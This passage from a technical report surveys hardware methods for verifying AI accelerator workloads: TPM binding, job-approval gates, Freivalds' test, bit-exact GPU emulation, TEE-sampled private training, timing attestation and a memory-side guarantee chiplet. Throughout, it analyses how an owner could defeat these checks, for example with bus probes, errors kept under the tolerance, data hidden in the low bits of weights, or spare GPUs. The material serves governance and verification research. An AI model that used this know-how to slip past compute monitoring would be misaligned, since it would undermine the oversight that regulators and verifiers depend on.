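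The designers cite "implementation constraints" as their reason for making the CCU a separate chip, not independence from the die, and they propose moving the root of trust onto the IPU in a later generation. That move makes sense for their purpose, which is to protect a customer's data from the server's operator, because it would remove an exposed connection.

### The exposed connection between two chips

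The CCU communicates with the IPU through the second microcontroller, which also manages the board's start-up and power. An attacker with physical access could read the data keys on their way to the IPU, or alter the measurement of that microcontroller's firmware on its way to the CCU. Vaswani and colleagues list both attacks as unmitigated, and their security claims assume that the microcontroller's firmware and the wires between the chips can be trusted.

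Ordinary servers have the same problem. Many contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores the processor's boot measurements and signs them on request. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft the industry body published for comment in May, covers attackers who insert a probe on the bus between the processor and the TPM. It does not discuss accelerators, but the attacks would apply to any discrete security chip that depends on measurements it receives from outside.

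A TPM combines each new measurement m with the value r already in a register, so the register becomes Hash(r ‖ m). An attacker who only adds a false measurement makes the final value wrong. But an attacker with a probe on the bus can replace the true measurements with the expected ones, and the TPM then signs the expected value for a compromised machine.

Encrypting the connection to the TPM does not stop an attacker who can switch TPMs. The attacker can let the processor send its true measurements to a decoy TPM while sending the expected ones to the real TPM, then reconnect the real TPM to the processor. Alternatively, the attacker can wait until the TPM has recorded an honest boot, trigger its reset line to clear the registers, and fill them with false values.

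The Trusted Computing Group proposes to bind the two chips as follows:

1. A root of trust inside the processor's package measures the early boot firmware and derives a key that depends on the result.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public key and adds it to those measurements. The processor's certificate now shows which TPM it was talking to.
3. The two chips authenticate each other and open an encrypted session. If a command goes missing or arrives altered, the firmware invalidates the processor's key until the next restart.
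4. Before handing over to later software, the early firmware creates a record in the TPM that disappears if the TPM resets. Only the early firmware's key can recreate it, and the firmware gives up that key straight away.
5. A remote verifier checks both chips' certificates and decides whether they belong together.

The draft excludes attacks that open either package, steal the chips' root secrets, read the processor's memory or exploit unknown software flaws. It also advises keeping measurements in the processor's own root of trust wherever possible, because a bus probe cannot reach them there.

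A similar binding between the CCU and the IPU would stop an attacker with access to the wires between them from reading keys or substituting another IPU. The IPU would need its own secret key and a small root of trust. This would be enough if the IPU die can be trusted, but a compromised die could authenticate itself correctly and then send false register values over the encrypted connection, or share its key with another device. The binding would therefore protect the identity that the CCU provides without making the CCU's check of the IPU any stronger.

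### Management controllers and replaceable modules

Most servers already contain a separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that could host an external root of trust. It lets operators start, monitor and update a server remotely, even when the main operating system is down. Some newer servers put this controller on a plug-in card that follows the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard. NVIDIA's NVL72 system uses a card that is about 10% smaller than the standard one but has the same electrical connections.

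Petrie and Aarne consider such a card one of the simpler places to put a guarantee processor. An operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard, and changing it is unlikely to slow the accelerators. The card already receives readings such as power use, and it might also be able to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe. A verifier could thus add its own hardware to the prover's existing machines.

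The main objection is that the card sits beside the data path, where it depends on readings that an attacker can falsify. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other devices from reading GPU memory directly, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode before the card could inspect a protected job.

Power readings are the most promising input because falsifying them requires physical changes to the hardware. They can show that an accelerator was busy when its owner reported it idle. They are much weaker evidence of which program it ran, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing them with other measurements. This would be a modest external check that the CCU lacks, but a prover with private access to the board could still alter the sensor or its wires.

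Management controllers also have a poor security record. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers depend on them, calls them "a potential compromise plane" because they have deep access to the system, often run third-party firmware and escape normal security monitoring. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium found that attackers could plant code in the firmware of a cloud server's controller, and that the code remained when the server passed to the next customer. A root of trust on a DC-SCM card should therefore have its own small processor and keys, separate from the management software. Even then, a card that is easy for a verifier to install is also easy for a prover to remove, unless a secure enclosure covers it.

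### WADJET and the approval of whole jobs

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a newer prototype in which a separate board decides which jobs an accelerator may start. The accelerator occupies part of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. A small gate in the same FPGA controls access to the accelerator.

To start one matrix multiplication, software normally writes 12 values to the accelerator's registers, including the memory addresses of the inputs and the output, the matrix sizes and a start command. In WADJET, the processor cannot reach these registers. The separate board encrypts and authenticates the complete list of values together with a sequence number. The gate holds the list until it has verified all of it, and rejects it if the sequence number is not higher than the last one accepted. It then marks the approval as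 used and writes the values to the registers.

Checking each write separately would be weaker than checking the whole job. El-Hadedy simulated an attacker who joins the beginning of one approved job to the end of another. When each write was checked separately, 8,000 of 11,000 such attempts started a job that nobody had approved. The whole-job rule released none of them.

In hardware tests with a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and rejected all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent again. A formal proof covers the gate's release logic for every possible input, but not the cipher or the finished circuit layout. Starting a protected job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which added 0.5% to 1.4% to the accelerator's run time. These figures exclude the time the separate board needs to approve and deliver a job.

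Unlike the CCU, WADJET can control an unmodified accelerator. Its gate can block a job, but it does not provide attestation, which would give a remote verifier signed evidence about the machine. The gate never reads from the accelerator, so it cannot check whether the accelerator followed its instructions. It determines where the accelerator reads, but bulk data bypass the gate, so it does not control what is stored there.

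The separation is also only partial, because the gate shares a chip with the accelerator. El-Hadedy assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically and that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA, but a prover who owns the board could break either assumption. WADJET gives an international verifier better evidence that a small circuit can enforce job approvals with little overhead than that such a circuit would withstand attacks in a hostile data centre.

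## A trusted host processor that rechecks an untrusted GPU

Several designs pair an untrusted GPU with a small trusted processor, usually the server's host processor running a checking program inside a TEE. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and the trusted processor can check the results because it receives both them and the inputs. Neither Graphcore's CCU nor WADJET's gate can do this check. The verifier then no longer depends on the GPU's keys, firmware or manufacturer for correct results, although it still depends on the TEE.

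The processor is far slower than the GPU, so it cannot repeat all the work. It can either apply a test that takes much less computation than the original work or repeat a small random sample of it.

### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for this in 1977. Suppose the GPU receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C as their product. The processor then does the following:

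1. It picks a random vector r with n entries.
2. It computes Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. It accepts C if A(Br) = Cr.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry dᵢⱼ. C passes only if Dr = 0, which requires dᵢ₁r₁ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0. Once all entries of r except rⱼ are fixed, exactly one value of rⱼ solves this equation.

Suppose the processor draws each entry from a finite field F, a finite set of numbers with exact arithmetic, such as the integers modulo a prime. If F has |F| elements, the processor draws the one bad value with probability 1/|F|. A wrong product therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/|F|, and passes s independent tests with probability at most 1/|F|ˢ. With a 31-bit prime, a single test misses a wrong product about once in two billion times.

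This bound holds only if the processor chooses r after receiving C, because anyone who knows r in advance can construct a wrong C that passes.

Each matrix-vector product takes n² multiplications, so the test takes 3n², while the standard way of computing AB takes n³, or n/3 times as many. For n = 4,096, the test needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, a factor of 1,365. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements on three chips, including an H100, in which the test's relative overhead fell in proportion to 1/n, consistent with this calculation.

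Moving the data can take longer than the multiplication itself. At its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 computes a product of this size in about 0.07 milliseconds. Sending the result to the host as 16-bit numbers takes about 0.5 milliseconds over PCIe, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Testing every product on the host processor would therefore slow the GPU down several times over. A checker on the memory side of the accelerator would avoid this problem.

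The saving also disappears when B is a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) points out, because the test takes as much computation as redoing the multiplication. This happens when a language model generates text for one user, since each new token requires multiplying the weight matrices by one vector. Serving many users together restores the saving. If a weight matrix W stays fixed, the processor can also compute rᵀW once and check each later result c = Wx by comparing (rᵀW)x with rᵀc. That takes 2n multiplications instead of n², but r must stay secret for as long as the processor reuses it.

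The test does not hide the data from the GPU. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) includes the test as an option in a system that computes on secret data, but only for matrices that the GPU is allowed to read anyway.

### Rounding errors and tolerances

GPUs usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. A(Br) and Cr therefore differ slightly even if the GPU worked correctly. The processor has to accept small differences, for example by requiring

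‖A(Br) − Cr‖ / ‖Cr‖ ≤ τ,

where the bars stand for the largest entry in absolute value and τ is the tolerance. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), τ comes from the rounding errors of correct products. For 16-bit arithmetic on a Blackwell GPU it was about 0.0006, and a corrupted product left a difference of 0.002, which is clearly too large to be rounding.

In the *Kernel Contracts* measurements, the test detected no errors below the tolerance, 48–83% of errors right at it, and all errors more than 1.5 times the tolerance. Repeating the test does not help detect errors below the tolerance, because every repetition allows the same difference. The test may be good enough for finding faulty hardware, but an owner who knows the tolerance can keep each falsification below it.

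One remedy is to convert the model's weights and inputs to whole numbers, so that the GPU's arithmetic is exact and the original bound applies. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that this does not work for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, because attention uses exponentials, which produce floating-point numbers. The paper's design leaves the whole attention calculation on the GPU and has the TEE check it with a floating-point version of Freivalds' test, using a tolerance taken from honest runs.

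### Reproducing GPU arithmetic bit for bit

The processor would not need a tolerance if it could reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly. This seemed impractical because the same model often returns slightly different numbers for the same input. These differences arise mainly because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 16-bit arithmetic, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 is 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) is 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

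*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of addition is usually fixed and that outsiders can discover it. Its tests used numbers chosen to reveal the order and the rounding in tensor cores, the matrix multiplication circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs. On the Ampere generation, a tensor core adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight. On Hopper, it adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit of precision. A simulation of these rules on an ordinary processor matched the GPU in every bit for 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices.

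Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, extended this approach to a whole language model, building on tensor-core models by Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, and others. In tests with unmodified AI software, repeated runs gave identical bits as long as five things stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the software versions
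- the number format of the weights
- the way the work is split across GPUs
- the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together

The only true randomness came from a few programs in which parallel threads add to a shared number in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya's emulator runs entirely on ordinary processors. It exactly reproduced about 71 million intermediate values of an attention calculation on an A100, and also a full pass through a model with four billion parameters. A verifier who knows the five conditions, the exact weights and the input can therefore demand identical bits. A hash of one value late in the computation is enough for this check, because almost any earlier change would alter that value. The prover therefore does not have to store all the intermediate values.

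Exact matching leaves an owner much less room to hide messages in the rounding errors or run modified software, but it doesn't reveal everything that ran on the GPU. The number of other requests in a batch affected a result, but their content did not. With inputs above about 4,000 tokens, the number had no effect either while the model was reading its input. An owner could therefore add unreported requests at that stage without changing the reported results.

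The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs and models without "experts", the specialised sub-networks that most leading models use, although Cankaya expects it to extend to models with them. The emulator's results for one step differed from an H100's in 38% of values for a 100-token input, because NVIDIA's library had switched to an undocumented program. Training is harder to recheck than inference because its backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, more often adds numbers in a random order. Developers can choose fixed-order alternatives, and the Chinese company DeepSeek already does.

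Exact reproduction is also slow. Badash and colleagues' simulator took 41 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor to compute an 8-bit product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, about 600,000 times as long as an H100 needs at peak speed. Freivalds' test can check a whole product with little computation, but it misses small errors. Exact recomputation catches these because it detects any changed bit, but it is too slow to use on more than a sample.

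### How many operations to check

Suppose the GPU returns wrong results for a fraction f of its operations. If the host rechecks k operations chosen independently at random, it catches at least one wrong result with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, because each check misses with probability 1 − f. For small f, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks. The same formula gives the chance of finding a tampered accelerator by random inspection.

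| Share of false operations | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on how many operations the GPU performed. For f = 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 checks are enough for a million operations or a trillion. The rule therefore works well for catching an owner who falsifies a steady share of a large workload, but poorly for catching a single false operation. It also assumes that checking a false operation always detects it. If the checks use a tolerance that misses half of the false operations, the processor needs twice as many checks.

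Above all, anyone who controls the GPU must be unable to predict which operations the trusted processor will recheck. Otherwise, they could compute those operations correctly and falsify the rest. The trusted processor must therefore wait until the GPU has delivered its result, or at least a hash of it, before drawing the random numbers that decide whether to check it. The sample must also come from a complete record of the GPU's work, because the processor cannot select operations that the owner never reported.

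Cankaya applies the rule to a large inference service. If 0.1% of the records are false, rechecking 3,200 requests has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. For requests of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that three server processors running at normal speed could recheck them all within a day. Emulation would require at least ten times as many processors. However, at the speed of the simulator in *Hawkeye*, which its developers had not optimised, the same work would need roughly 15,000 M4 Pro processors. The number of processors needed for exact rechecking thus depends heavily on how fast emulators can become.

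A verifier could use GPUs of the same model instead. That would be much faster, but a flaw or backdoor common to all GPUs of that model could produce the same wrong result twice.

### Certified private training on older GPUs

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete recent example of sampling by a trusted host processor. Its system certifies that a company trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single person's data from the finished model. The system was designed for GPUs without their own TEE, such as the A100.

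At each training step, the computer calculates each example's gradient, which indicates how the weights should change to improve the result. Differentially private training clips (shortens) any gradient above a set length and adds random noise to the average gradient. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave out the noise while claiming to have added it.

The TEE on the host processor keeps the official copy of the model, generates the noise and decides which steps to check. The GPU calculates, clips and averages the gradients. One step proceeds as follows:

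1. The GPU sends the averaged gradient to the TEE, which rejects it if it is longer than clipping allows.
2. The TEE secretly decides at random, with probability p, whether to check this step.
3. The TEE releases the random seed for the noise. Both sides add the same noise and update their copies of the model. Because the seed arrives only now, the owner cannot adapt the gradient to the noise.
4. If the step was selected, the TEE recalculates the entire averaged gradient in the background, from the same data and the same model, and compares the two.

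The TEE issues a certificate only after all the selected steps have passed.

If the TEE independently rechecks each step with probability p and the owner falsifies m steps, the TEE catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.1 and 50 false steps, that probability is 99.5%. At this rate of rechecking, training language models took 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary private training on the same GPU. Training entirely inside the TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

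If a step takes about nine times as long in the TEE as on the GPU, checking one step in ten keeps the TEE busy about 90% of the time. Checking 15% of the steps exceeds its capacity, so the overhead rose to as much as 30%. For an image-recognition network that ran 20 times slower in the TEE, Ge and colleagues used checking probabilities of only p = 0.02 and p = 0.05. At those rates, the chance of detecting at least one of 50 false steps falls to 64% and 92%, respectively.

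This limits how far the design can scale. The experiments used one GPU, 64 processor cores and versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are small models by current standards. If a cluster were 1,000 times as fast as its trusted processors, the processors could check at most one step in 1,000. The owner could then falsify about 3,000 steps before the chance of detection reached 95%.

Ge and colleagues do not reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly, so their checks must allow small differences. To keep an owner from exploiting this tolerance at every step, they add up the small differences and abort the training run if the total grows too large. Larger differences trigger a second, more precise calculation. For the GPT-2 models, hidden deviations have at most a 5% chance of adding up to more than 9.5 times the clipping length without an abort. In their tests, deviations adding up to 9.5 times the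 clipping length helped a dishonest trainer about as much as 9.5 completely forged steps.

They accept that an owner may go undetected with fewer than 50 false steps. In their experiments, 50 false steps improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on most tasks and by 2.3 points at most, with no measurable loss of privacy. But the owner in those experiments was trying to improve the model. In the worst case they calculate, an owner who instead uses the false steps to expose one particular person could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

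The certificate is also only as reliable as the TEE. The prototype used AMD's SEV-SNP, and the company that might want to cheat has physical access to the server, so it could try the memory-bus attacks that have already extracted keys from such TEEs.

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computation was correct which anyone can check without seeing the private data, would make the trusted processor unnecessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing one for a single fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. An overhead of 15% is small by comparison, which is a strong argument for trusted hardware wherever the verifier can accept the TEE.

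### Correct answers within a deadline

Rechecking shows that reported results are correct, but the GPU may also have done other work. Timing-based attestation tries to rule this out by giving the GPU a task that occupies the whole device and measuring how long the answer takes. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes earlier systems, such as SWATT and Pioneer, that did this for ordinary processors.

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, brought the method to NVIDIA's A100. Their verifier runs in a TEE on the host processor:

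1. The verifier loads a small program onto the GPU and sends it fresh random numbers.
2. The program reads its own code in an order that depends on these numbers and combines what it reads into a checksum. In every round, it also changes some of its own instructions according to the checksum so far.
3. The verifier calculates the same checksum independently. It accepts the answer only if the value is correct and arrived before the deadline.
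4. The verifier and the program agree on a secret key. The program then hashes the customer's code, so that the verifier can confirm it before it runs.

A correct checksum alone is weak evidence that the code is unaltered, since an attacker could run altered code and calculate the checksum from a clean copy. Redirecting reads to that copy takes extra instructions in every round, and these delay the answer because the original program already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units and registers (its fastest storage) fully occupied. The method needs no secret key inside the GPU, so there is no key for an attacker to extract.

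The deadline works only if the verifier knows how fast the hardware is. Suppose the genuine program takes time t and the altered one takes (1 + d)t. On a GPU that is s times as fast, the altered program takes only (1 + d)t/s, so it meets the deadline if s is at least 1 + d. If tampering adds 10% to the running time, a GPU that is 10% faster cancels the delay. A second GPU could also cancel it by doing part of the calculation.

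Ivanov and colleagues therefore assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed, and that the attacker has no access to a faster GPU. This is plausible for a closed machine with a known configuration, but much less so for a prover who owns many accelerators, unless a secure enclosure keeps other hardware away.

The genuine program must also be as fast as possible, because an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to forge the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues had to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's undocumented instruction format, and they concede they could not fully control the timing without the manufacturer's help. They also assume the GPU's circuits work as intended, but a chip with a hidden backdoor could return the right checksum on time and misbehave afterwards.

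Even if the GPU die is trustworthy, the check covers the code only when it is loaded. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that an attacker can exploit a programming error to divert a GPU program while it runs, which this check would miss.

### Timing and memory as signs of use

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, set a more modest goal. They ask whether timing can indicate that a GPU is busy with something else, even if the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. They tested four kinds of task:

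- hash puzzles that many threads can work on in parallel
- long chains of calculations that must run one after another
- large matrix multiplications for the tensor cores, whose results the verifier can check with Freivalds' test
- a test of whether certain data are still in the GPU's memory

The first three tasks took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But these tasks have to run continuously, which uses power and slows down legitimate work.

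The memory test fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data that cannot be compressed. Occasionally, at unpredictable times, the verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that requires reading scattered parts of the data. If the owner has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a large model, the GPU must fetch them over PCIe. In 550 measurements, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, and the two cases were easy to tell apart by response time. The test used little power, but it permanently occupies most of the GPU's memory, so it is better suited to showing that a GPU is idle, or running only small models, than to monitoring one in full use.

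These results show that the signals exist, but Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden use.

Additional hardware is again the main weakness. An owner could keep the random data on a second H100 and forward the verifier's requests to it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a margin of 350 milliseconds would leave time to reach a GPU on another continent. The verifier would have to set the deadline much closer to the normal response time.

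Monfared and colleagues try to exclude other GPU models by including a fingerprint of the GPU's rounding errors in the task. They accept that an identical GPU would pass. The fingerprint is also weak evidence of the GPU's model because it comes from a fixed calculation. An owner who has run that calculation once on the right model can reuse the result on different hardware.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to recognise an individual GPU by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. On one GPU under full load, this timing pattern hardly changed in six hours. It also distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but they were different products, so the experiment does not show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. It also does not rule out a host that records and replays the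 pattern. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to "cooperative hosts".

A second GPU is less of a problem for a limit on total computing power if the verifier challenges all declared GPUs at the same moment. The owner then needs one undeclared GPU to answer for each declared one that is secretly busy, and could have run the secret work on those undeclared GPUs instead. Timing tests could therefore restrict what an owner does with declared hardware, provided that someone else keeps track of how many GPUs the owner has, for example through the supply-chain monitoring that Shavit proposes.

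## A guarantee chiplet under the high-bandwidth memory

A trusted host processor can recheck an accelerator's results, but it receives the data over PCIe, which carries only a small part of what passes between the accelerator and its memory. A checker beside the memory would avoid this bottleneck. James Petrie, who also co-wrote the flexHEG proposal, proposes such a checker in *Guaranteeable Memory*, an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks. He presented the idea in July 2025 at ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*.

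The chiplet would observe everything the compute die reads from or writes to its memory. As evidence, it could then provide snapshots of the memory, records of GPU instructions, and checks of randomly chosen computations and data transfers. Petrie claims three advantages for this position: the chiplet observes the memory directly, it would suit accelerators from several vendors because they share the HBM standard, and an attacker can hardly reach it inside the package. The evidence is meant to be reliable even if no other component, including the compute die, can be trusted.

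The public abstract contains no circuit design, performance estimate or test result, and no prototype is publicly known. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed the chiplet among proposed solutions, and its own design monitors the network instead. Anyone judging the idea has to rely on related research, mainly the flexHEG report by Petrie and Aarne, Shavit's plan for memory snapshots, and recent studies of HBM hardware.

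### Snapshots that an auditor can replay

During a large training run, each accelerator holds a part of the model's weights, called a shard, in its HBM. Every training step changes the shard, so its contents at any moment depend on all the data and settings used so far. Shavit uses this as a fingerprint of the run:

1. At random moments, the accelerator's firmware freezes the chip and copies the shard ω to the host, where the prover stores it.
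2. The firmware computes h = Hash(ω) and saves h where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The prover keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. An inspector later reads h from the accelerator and asks for ω and the transcript. The prover cannot substitute another shard, because its hash would differ.
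5. An auditor picks pairs of checkpoints that lie k steps apart, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, and repeats the training between them. The segment passes if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε, where W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the auditor's result and ε allows for rounding differences.

At first, the prover would hand over only hashes of the transcript. The replay would run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the auditor would never see the weights or the data.

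Each accelerator needs to take only a few snapshots. If a forbidden run occupies a share q of the prover's accelerators for T days, and each accelerator takes an average of f snapshots a day at random times, then a randomly chosen accelerator holds a snapshot from the run with probability q(1 − e^(−fT)). With one snapshot every ten days and a run of 30 days, this probability is about 0.95q, so taking snapshots more often could barely raise it.

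A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days would need about 49,000 H100s at peak speed. If the prover owns 100,000, inspectors who examine four of them have a better than 90% chance of finding a snapshot. If the accelerators could be anywhere among ten million, inspectors need to examine about 500 a month for the same chance. For smaller runs of around 10²⁵ operations, and a world stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit calculates that 232,000 inspections a year are needed. That would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

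In Shavit's version, the accelerator's own firmware takes the snapshots. Shavit concedes that a chipmaker colluding with the prover could supply firmware that has a hidden way to switch off the logging. A chiplet under the memory would compute the hash itself, so the verifier would no longer depend on that firmware.

The chiplet would still have to keep the memory from changing while it hashes, and the prover needs an exact copy of what was hashed. Copying an H100's 80 GB to the host over PCIe takes about 1.25 seconds. A pause of that length every ten days has little effect on a single accelerator, but accelerators in a training run wait for one another. If 49,000 of them paused at different times, there would be 4,900 pauses a day, which could stall the whole run for 7% of the time. Copying only the weights would shorten the pauses, and a shared random schedule would let all the accelerators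 pause together.

The chiplet might also avoid the freeze by saving the old contents of each block just before the accelerator overwrites it, though this would require some spare memory. *A 3D-Stacked Architecture for Secure Memory Acquisition* (Cox, Yan and colleagues, 2016) proposed using stacked memory to take snapshots because earlier methods either produced inconsistent copies or slowed down running programs.

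The transcript is the harder problem, because a prover could report one long training run as many short ones, each starting from supposedly random weights that are actually the final weights of the previous run. Shavit would therefore require the prover to generate the starting weights from a short seed, and to log a hash of the settings and data before training begins. The second requirement does not suit reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training. Other researchers have fooled early replay schemes with forged transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure scheme as an open problem.

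Accelerators also run programs such as climate models, which leave no neural network weights in memory. Shavit knows of no reliable way to tell these jobs apart from training and would exempt some chips from logging until there is one.

### Records of GPU instructions

The programs a GPU runs are also stored in its memory, so the chiplet would have access to their machine code when the GPU fetches it. It could hash the code and compare the hash with a list of programs the prover has declared. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one requires the fewest resources because programs are tiny compared with weights.

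Instruction monitoring is also the weakest against a compromised die. Petrie and Aarne consider it useful only if the accelerator executes the instructions faithfully. A compromised die could fetch the declared program and run a different one. Even an uncompromised GPU keeps recently used instructions on the die, so a single fetch may serve thousands of executions. Monitoring from the chiplet would therefore show which code the GPU loaded but not how often it ran.

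The record is more useful for interpreting the other evidence. A chiplet can detect two arrays leaving memory and a third returning, but it cannot determine from that traffic alone what calculation should connect them. The declared program specifies the calculation, so the chiplet can check whether the arrays are consistent with it.

### Rechecking random computations

After the compute die writes a result to memory, the chiplet would decide at random whether to check it by recalculating it from the inputs. To check a transfer between two accelerators, the chiplets at both ends could compare a hash of the block that left one memory with a hash of the block that arrived in the other.

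Petrie and Aarne write that it would be useful if the guarantee processor could double-check the work of one streaming multiprocessor, one of the many identical units among which a GPU divides its work. They count 192 of these units in a Blackwell chip, so a checker of this size would have 1/192 of the chip's computing power and cover about 0.5% of its work.

If the die falsifies a single operation, the chiplet misses it 99.5% of the time. If it falsifies 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is

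1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

About 574 false operations are enough for a 95% chance of detection if the chiplet decides independently whether to check each operation. If the 1,000 false operations all belong to one block that the chiplet either checks or skips as a whole, the chance of detection falls back to 0.5%.

A checker of this size would be far larger than an ordinary security chip. Even 1/192 of an older H100 can perform about five trillion 16-bit operations per second. Adding computing power makes the chiplet harder to audit, and ease of auditing is one of the main reasons to build it.

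Freivalds' test needs only 3/n as many multiplications as an n × n matrix product, which is less than 1/192 once n exceeds 576. If arithmetic were the only limit, the same checker could test every product of large matrices instead of one in 192. But the test's rounding tolerance would remain a weakness. To recalculate results exactly instead, the chiplet would need to reproduce the rounding of each GPU model, so one design would no longer suit all accelerators.

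### Work that never reaches the memory

All three kinds of evidence depend on significant work passing through the HBM. This is largely true for ordinary software, because the weights of a large model do not fit on the compute die. An H100 has about 50 MB of shared cache and roughly 70 MB in registers and smaller caches, compared with 80 GB of HBM. When it generates text for a few users, it must read nearly all the weights from HBM for each token.

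Intermediate results, however, may never reach the memory. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes 34 MB, which is small enough for one program to leave in the shared cache for the next to use. Programmers also merge several steps into one program to avoid memory traffic. Only the inputs and outputs of a merged program would reach the chiplet, so it would have to recalculate the whole program to check any part of it.

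A determined owner could go further and spread a secret model over the dies of a whole cluster. Ten thousand H100s have about 1.2 TB of on-die memory in total. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, including the values that guide each update, so the cluster could hold at most 75 billion weights. In practice it would hold fewer, because intermediate results also need space. A model that size would leave no on-die memory for a declared job to run at the same time. The accelerators would also have to exchange far more data over their links, which an observer on the network could notice. The method looks expensive and awkward, but an owner could attempt it with unmodified chips.

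The accelerator die can also work on data from outside its own HBM. A neighbouring accelerator's memory has its own chiplet, but the host's memory does not. PCIe delivers data from the host at only about 2% of the speed of an H100's HBM, which would severely slow most secret jobs that relied on it. The lack of a chiplet monitoring host memory matters more in newer designs, which connect the host processor much more closely to the GPU.

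### Encrypted and disguised contents

If a die encrypted everything it wrote, the chiplet would receive meaningless data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would use roughly a tenth of the die's computing power.

The verifier can require the prover to explain what is in the memory, so the chiplet doesn't need to break the encryption. Each snapshot would have to match declared weights, data or programs, and a large block of random-looking bytes that matches none of them would count as a violation.

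Data disguised as model weights is harder to rule out than encrypted data. The lowest bits of a model's weights look nearly random, and an auditor who allows for rounding differences cannot require exact values for them. If a die hid data in the lowest two bits of every 16-bit number, it could hide 10 GB in a full 80 GB memory. Reproducing the training run bit for bit would reveal this, which is another reason to fix the order of addition.

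This design conflicts with customers' interest in secrecy. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs hold plaintext in HBM during computation, and encrypting the HBM would be a natural defence against anyone who opens the package. If the HBM were encrypted, the chiplet would need the key. It could then read every secret of the workload, and a flaw in it could leak the weights. Petrie and Aarne's requirements for any guarantee processor accordingly include that it have no surveillance backdoors or deliberate security flaws.

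### Eight partial views of one computation

Accelerators spread neighbouring addresses over all their HBM stacks so that the stacks can work in parallel. A B200 GPU has eight stacks, so a chiplet under one of them would have access to roughly an eighth of every array, in small scattered pieces.

This does little harm to snapshots, because each chiplet can sign a hash of its own share and the auditor can put the shares together afterwards. But all eight chiplets have to take the snapshot at the same moment, or the die could move hidden data out of each stack just before that stack's snapshot.

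Rechecking requires the chiplets to exchange data during the run. Freivalds' test happens to divide well. With the test's random vector r, each entry of the product Br is a sum,

(Br)ᵢ = bᵢ₁r₁ + bᵢ₂r₂ + … + bᵢₙrₙ.

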